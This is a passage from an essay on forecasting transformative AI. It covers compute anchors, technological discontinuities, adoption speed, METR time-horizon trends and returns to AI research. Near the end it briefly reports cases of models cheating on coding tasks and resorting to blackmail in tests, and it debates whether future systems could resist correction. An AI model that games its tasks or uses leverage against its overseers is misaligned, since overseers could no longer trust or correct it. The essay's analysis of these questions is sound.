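A more direct test became possible in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations in training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves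 room for the largest models to have used more.

Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, so compute used in 2026 has to be converted. If efficiency tripled each year for six years, 10^26 operations in 2026 do the work of about 7 × 10^28 in 2020. If models like these are close to transformative, the estimate based on a year-long horizon was more than ten million times too high, and the evolution anchor was further off still. The evolution anchor makes more sense as an upper limit, since succeeding with far less compute wouldn't refute it. People have argued over whether it should include the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, but one commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* remarked that nobody will get anywhere near the limit anyway.

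Recent results also cast doubt on the day-long horizon. By February 2026, models were close to completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and later models have gone further. But by the illustrative numbers above, training for a day-long horizon should take over 100,000 times as much computation as was used to train these models. Perhaps models can learn long tasks without practising each one from start to finish, or perhaps the tests leave out much of what makes real projects long.

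The one-second horizon, at 10^29, fits the new figure well. The lifetime anchor was in the right region but too low as a threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to the brain's computation over some twenty human lifetimes, and it was not transformative. Most of the 2026 Claude models are far more capable and used at most about five times as much computation as GPT-4. The same amount of computation can evidently produce very different abilities depending on the method. If transformative AI turns out to need much more computation than today's models used, the higher anchors will look more accurate again.

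### Whether minds fit on one scale

Forecasters who compare brains by size, or estimate how much computation "human-level" AI requires, assume that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. The AI researcher François Chollet denied this in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings, and doubted that a human brain would cope in the body of an octopus. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem.

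Yudkowsky replied that nobody has to solve every possible problem. The actual world is full of regularities, and a mind that is good at finding them will do well at many tasks its ancestors never faced. Humans, for instance, can travel in space, though their ancestors were never selected for it. Salamon and colleagues had made a similar point about the theorems in 2010, arguing that if one kind of intelligence helps with many tasks, those tasks must have something in common. This seems a good answer to the theorems, though it shows only that some minds are more general than others, not that all minds can be ranked by generality.

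In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so two equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An absurd mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a high IQ score show that it has the other abilities that people with high scores usually have.

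Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* puts AI models on a single scale to track and project progress. Such an index can be useful for comparing systems built in similar ways, but even then the ranking can depend on the measure. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. On Anthropic's index of tested abilities, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although the testing conditions varied.

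Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument weakens the anchors more than the case for an intelligence explosion. If AI abilities are this uneven, no single amount of computation corresponds to the human level, because proving theorems may need a very different amount from running a household. An explosion requires AI systems that keep getting better at AI research. They could do that while remaining worse than a child at something else, so the case for an explosion doesn't depend on a general ranking of minds.

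## Earlier technologies and the record of AI itself

Evolution and the human brain each give forecasters one case of high intelligence to reason from. The history of technology contains hundreds of cases of people deliberately improving something, so forecasters can at least count how often progress came in a leap.

### How often technologies leap

The fullest count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group had expanded by 2020 to 38 trends, ranging from bridge spans to syphilis deaths. For each trend, the researchers extended the earlier rate of progress to work out how many years early each new record came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the record came 95 years early.

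*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) counts a jump as large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and as robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The paper discusses each of the ten events that produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
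| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
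| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The figure for nuclear weapons depends heavily on how the earlier trend is extended. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. If the earlier progress was exponential, power doubled every 500 years, and the remaining eleven doublings would have taken about 5,600 years, close to AI Impacts' figure. If it was linear, reaching that power would have taken three million years. The jump was enormous either way, but only in power per weight. Grace found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made a given explosion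 cheaper.

She suggests several possible reasons for the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so nobody could start with a weak version and improve it.

Aircraft broke the Atlantic speed record by a wide margin for a different reason, which is that they were already much faster than ships by the time they could fly that far. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it had been able to cross the ocean. But planes needed a range of some 1,600 miles to make the crossing, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. When Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner. Records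 for airspeed itself show no jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress until 1956.

AI could cross a threshold in much the same way. A self-driving car has to be safe in every respect before anyone lets it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts doubts that this makes AI special, because the same thing should happen whenever one kind of machine replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. The transatlantic cases suggest that someone watching the right measure could see such a jump coming. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so anyone who plotted the progress of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that the first to cross would be far faster than any plane.

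Some of the ten jumps mattered little at the time. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Jumps of ten years or more were much more common in features of products, such as their size, than in other measures (4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7). A sudden rise on a single AI test may therefore mean little if the test measures one feature that nobody had tried hard to improve.

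### Choosing a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. That overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts looked for them by collecting suggestions, offering a bounty for more, and studying the promising ones. It treats the figure as something like an upper bound, while noting that it may have missed some jumps in trends with short records.

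Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who also contributed to the investigation, tried to avoid the problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 12 of them had made a big jump. He then assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and Sempere thought the checks were too strict because they exclude the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

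How common jumps appear also depends on whether one measures them per year or as a share of progress. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or about 1% in a decade, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Similarly, if a measure rises by one unit a year for a thousand years and also leaps once by 160 units, the leap takes up a thousandth of the time but accounts for about 14% of the total rise.

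For AI, 14% seems the better starting point. The field advances about as far in a few years as bridge building did in centuries, so a rate per calendar year probably understates the chance that the step to HLMI comes in one jump. But the selection of trends inflates the 14% figure too. People worried about AI also usually care about many abilities at once. If twenty unrelated abilities each have a 1% chance of jumping within a decade, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

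Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in pace. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. Part of it may come from the method, since the first results of a faster trend will look early when compared with the slower trend before it. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress instead of a return to the old pace.

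### Electricity and the limits on adoption

Other forecasters use the history of technology to predict how quickly a new invention changes the world. Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78%, but that was 45 years after a factory first used one. Devine (1983) describes this shift as perhaps the fastest and most complete energy transition of all.

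In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue that inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them each have their own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly.

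One such limit is the need to experiment. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a system that drives cars or books travel has to learn by failing in real conditions, and people may not want to be its test subjects. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could only safely expand testing a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in economic policy and drug testing, because societies will limit how many experiments can be run.

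*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data current AI needs, which could fall. This is a fair point about practice at the wheel, but a teenager also brings some sixteen years of experience of how things move. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, adds that people already adapt to expensive experiments. Programmers try things and fix what breaks, while engineers who build space probes think much harder beforehand and pack in as many experiments as they can. A better reasoner could presumably get more from each trial, but it would still need five years to observe a drug's five-year effects.

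The two sides also disagree about whose behaviour determines how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor found that hospitals and courts mostly still used simple, decades-old statistical models. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users matter more than the most cautious institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Such figures can overstate how much people use AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

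The group's better argument is that an intelligence explosion requires adoption mainly by AI companies, which are skilled at using AI and face little regulation. Factory electrification is weak evidence about such companies. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the companies. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They may well be right about the economy, but their reply doesn't settle how capable the systems inside the companies could become in the meantime. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a related objection, that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that wouldn't show that AI belongs with past technologies.

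By November 2026 the position had moved somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take the automation of AI research seriously, whereas the 2025 guide had described the field as nowhere close to it. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of social change, but they now treat the obstacles as something to study and reduce. If slow clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know whether regulators could redesign the trials or computer simulations could replace some of them.

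### What AI's own history shows

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no result ten years ahead of the trend in either. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead stands out. AlexNet, the image classifier that drew many researchers to neural networks in 2012, was less than ten years ahead, though it could be compared with only two years of earlier competition results.

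Before 2021, people also drew on broader patterns in the field. If Sutton's "bitter lesson" holds, HLMI may not require a long list of separate insights, and progress should be fairly steady as long as computation keeps getting cheaper. Progress in language models has largely supported the lesson. Recent gains from better algorithms are also compatible with it if the new methods are general.

Hanson also took citations as evidence of steady progress, since he saw no sign that they were more concentrated on a few papers in AI than in other fields. But citations are a doubtful measure of breakthroughs. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it was harder for new ideas to break through in fields that published more papers. Heavy citation of the transformer,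 the network design behind most language models, could therefore reflect a great insight, researchers following the crowd, or both.

Direct measurements are now much more informative. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR had earlier estimated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

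At the older rate, a one-hour horizon would have taken about 33 months to reach 27 hours, but it took about 20. The models are therefore a little over a year ahead of the earlier trend. This comparison is rough because METR has since introduced harder tasks, but the lead is far less than ten years. Ten years is an extreme standard in a field this fast, though, and a much smaller leap could still catch everyone unprepared. A ten-year leap would mean about 17 doublings at the old rate, so a single model would have had to go from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take about 70 working years.

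So far, AI progress seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this. Land speed records are a partial precedent. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the rate at which the record rose went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year, but no record was ten years ahead of the long-run linear trend.

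Kapoor and colleagues would add that most of these tasks are easy to check. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents produced. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap may be more in how good the models are than in whether they are improving.

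Whether the pace keeps rising depends on the returns to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated these in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which puts numbers on the MTAIR question of how fast the difficulty of improvements grows. They ask how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Call this number *r*. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, which gives a simple rule:

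time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If *r* is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96 months. The dividing line is 1, where every doubling takes 12 months.

Eth and Davidson found evidence that *r* is above 1, using past gains in efficiency and the growth of research effort. Their data come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers and how much from the extra experiments those chips allowed. Eth and Davidson recognise that limited computing power and long training runs would slow the process, but think AI systems could find ways around both.

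AI Impacts had been sceptical of this kind of argument because feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, but it said that a quantitative model pointing to very fast growth could make the argument strong. Eth and Davidson offer such a model, and METR's assessment suggests that the loop has at least started. None of this requires a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project says its own forecast contains none, and compares rapid growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski.

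### Whether direct evidence replaces analogy

People can now measure AI systems directly, so they may have little use for the older comparisons. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) uses war as an example. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, so that is a reasonable starting guess for the next one. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the Russo-Ukrainian war has caused fewer than a million, because almost any evidence about that war outweighs the statistics of wars in general. According to the post, broad analogies may have been reasonable in 2005, but people can now observe how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than a broad analogy.

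*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky and Soares's warnings. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of models cheating on coding tasks and resorting to blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it is poor evidence of alien motives.

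Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence because developers train models to produce it. Barnett and colleagues respond that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since the cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office. But we trust the coworker partly because we have met many people and know how such offers usually turn out, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems much more capable than today's.

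The war example also depends on the evidence being about the case in question. Our direct evidence is about today's models, but the dispute is over their successors. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If so, current AI is itself only an analogy for future AI. It is a much closer analogy than evolution, since developers will probably build the next systems with similar methods and data, but it weakens as the difference in ability grows. Current AI should therefore be a better guide to next year's progress than to the motives of a system that could resist correction.

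Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate levels of power, which would let people find and fix problems at each level. The lack of large jumps so far supports this view. But at the current rate, the time horizon METR measures grows about tenfold in a year, so developers may have only months to learn from one level before they reach the next.
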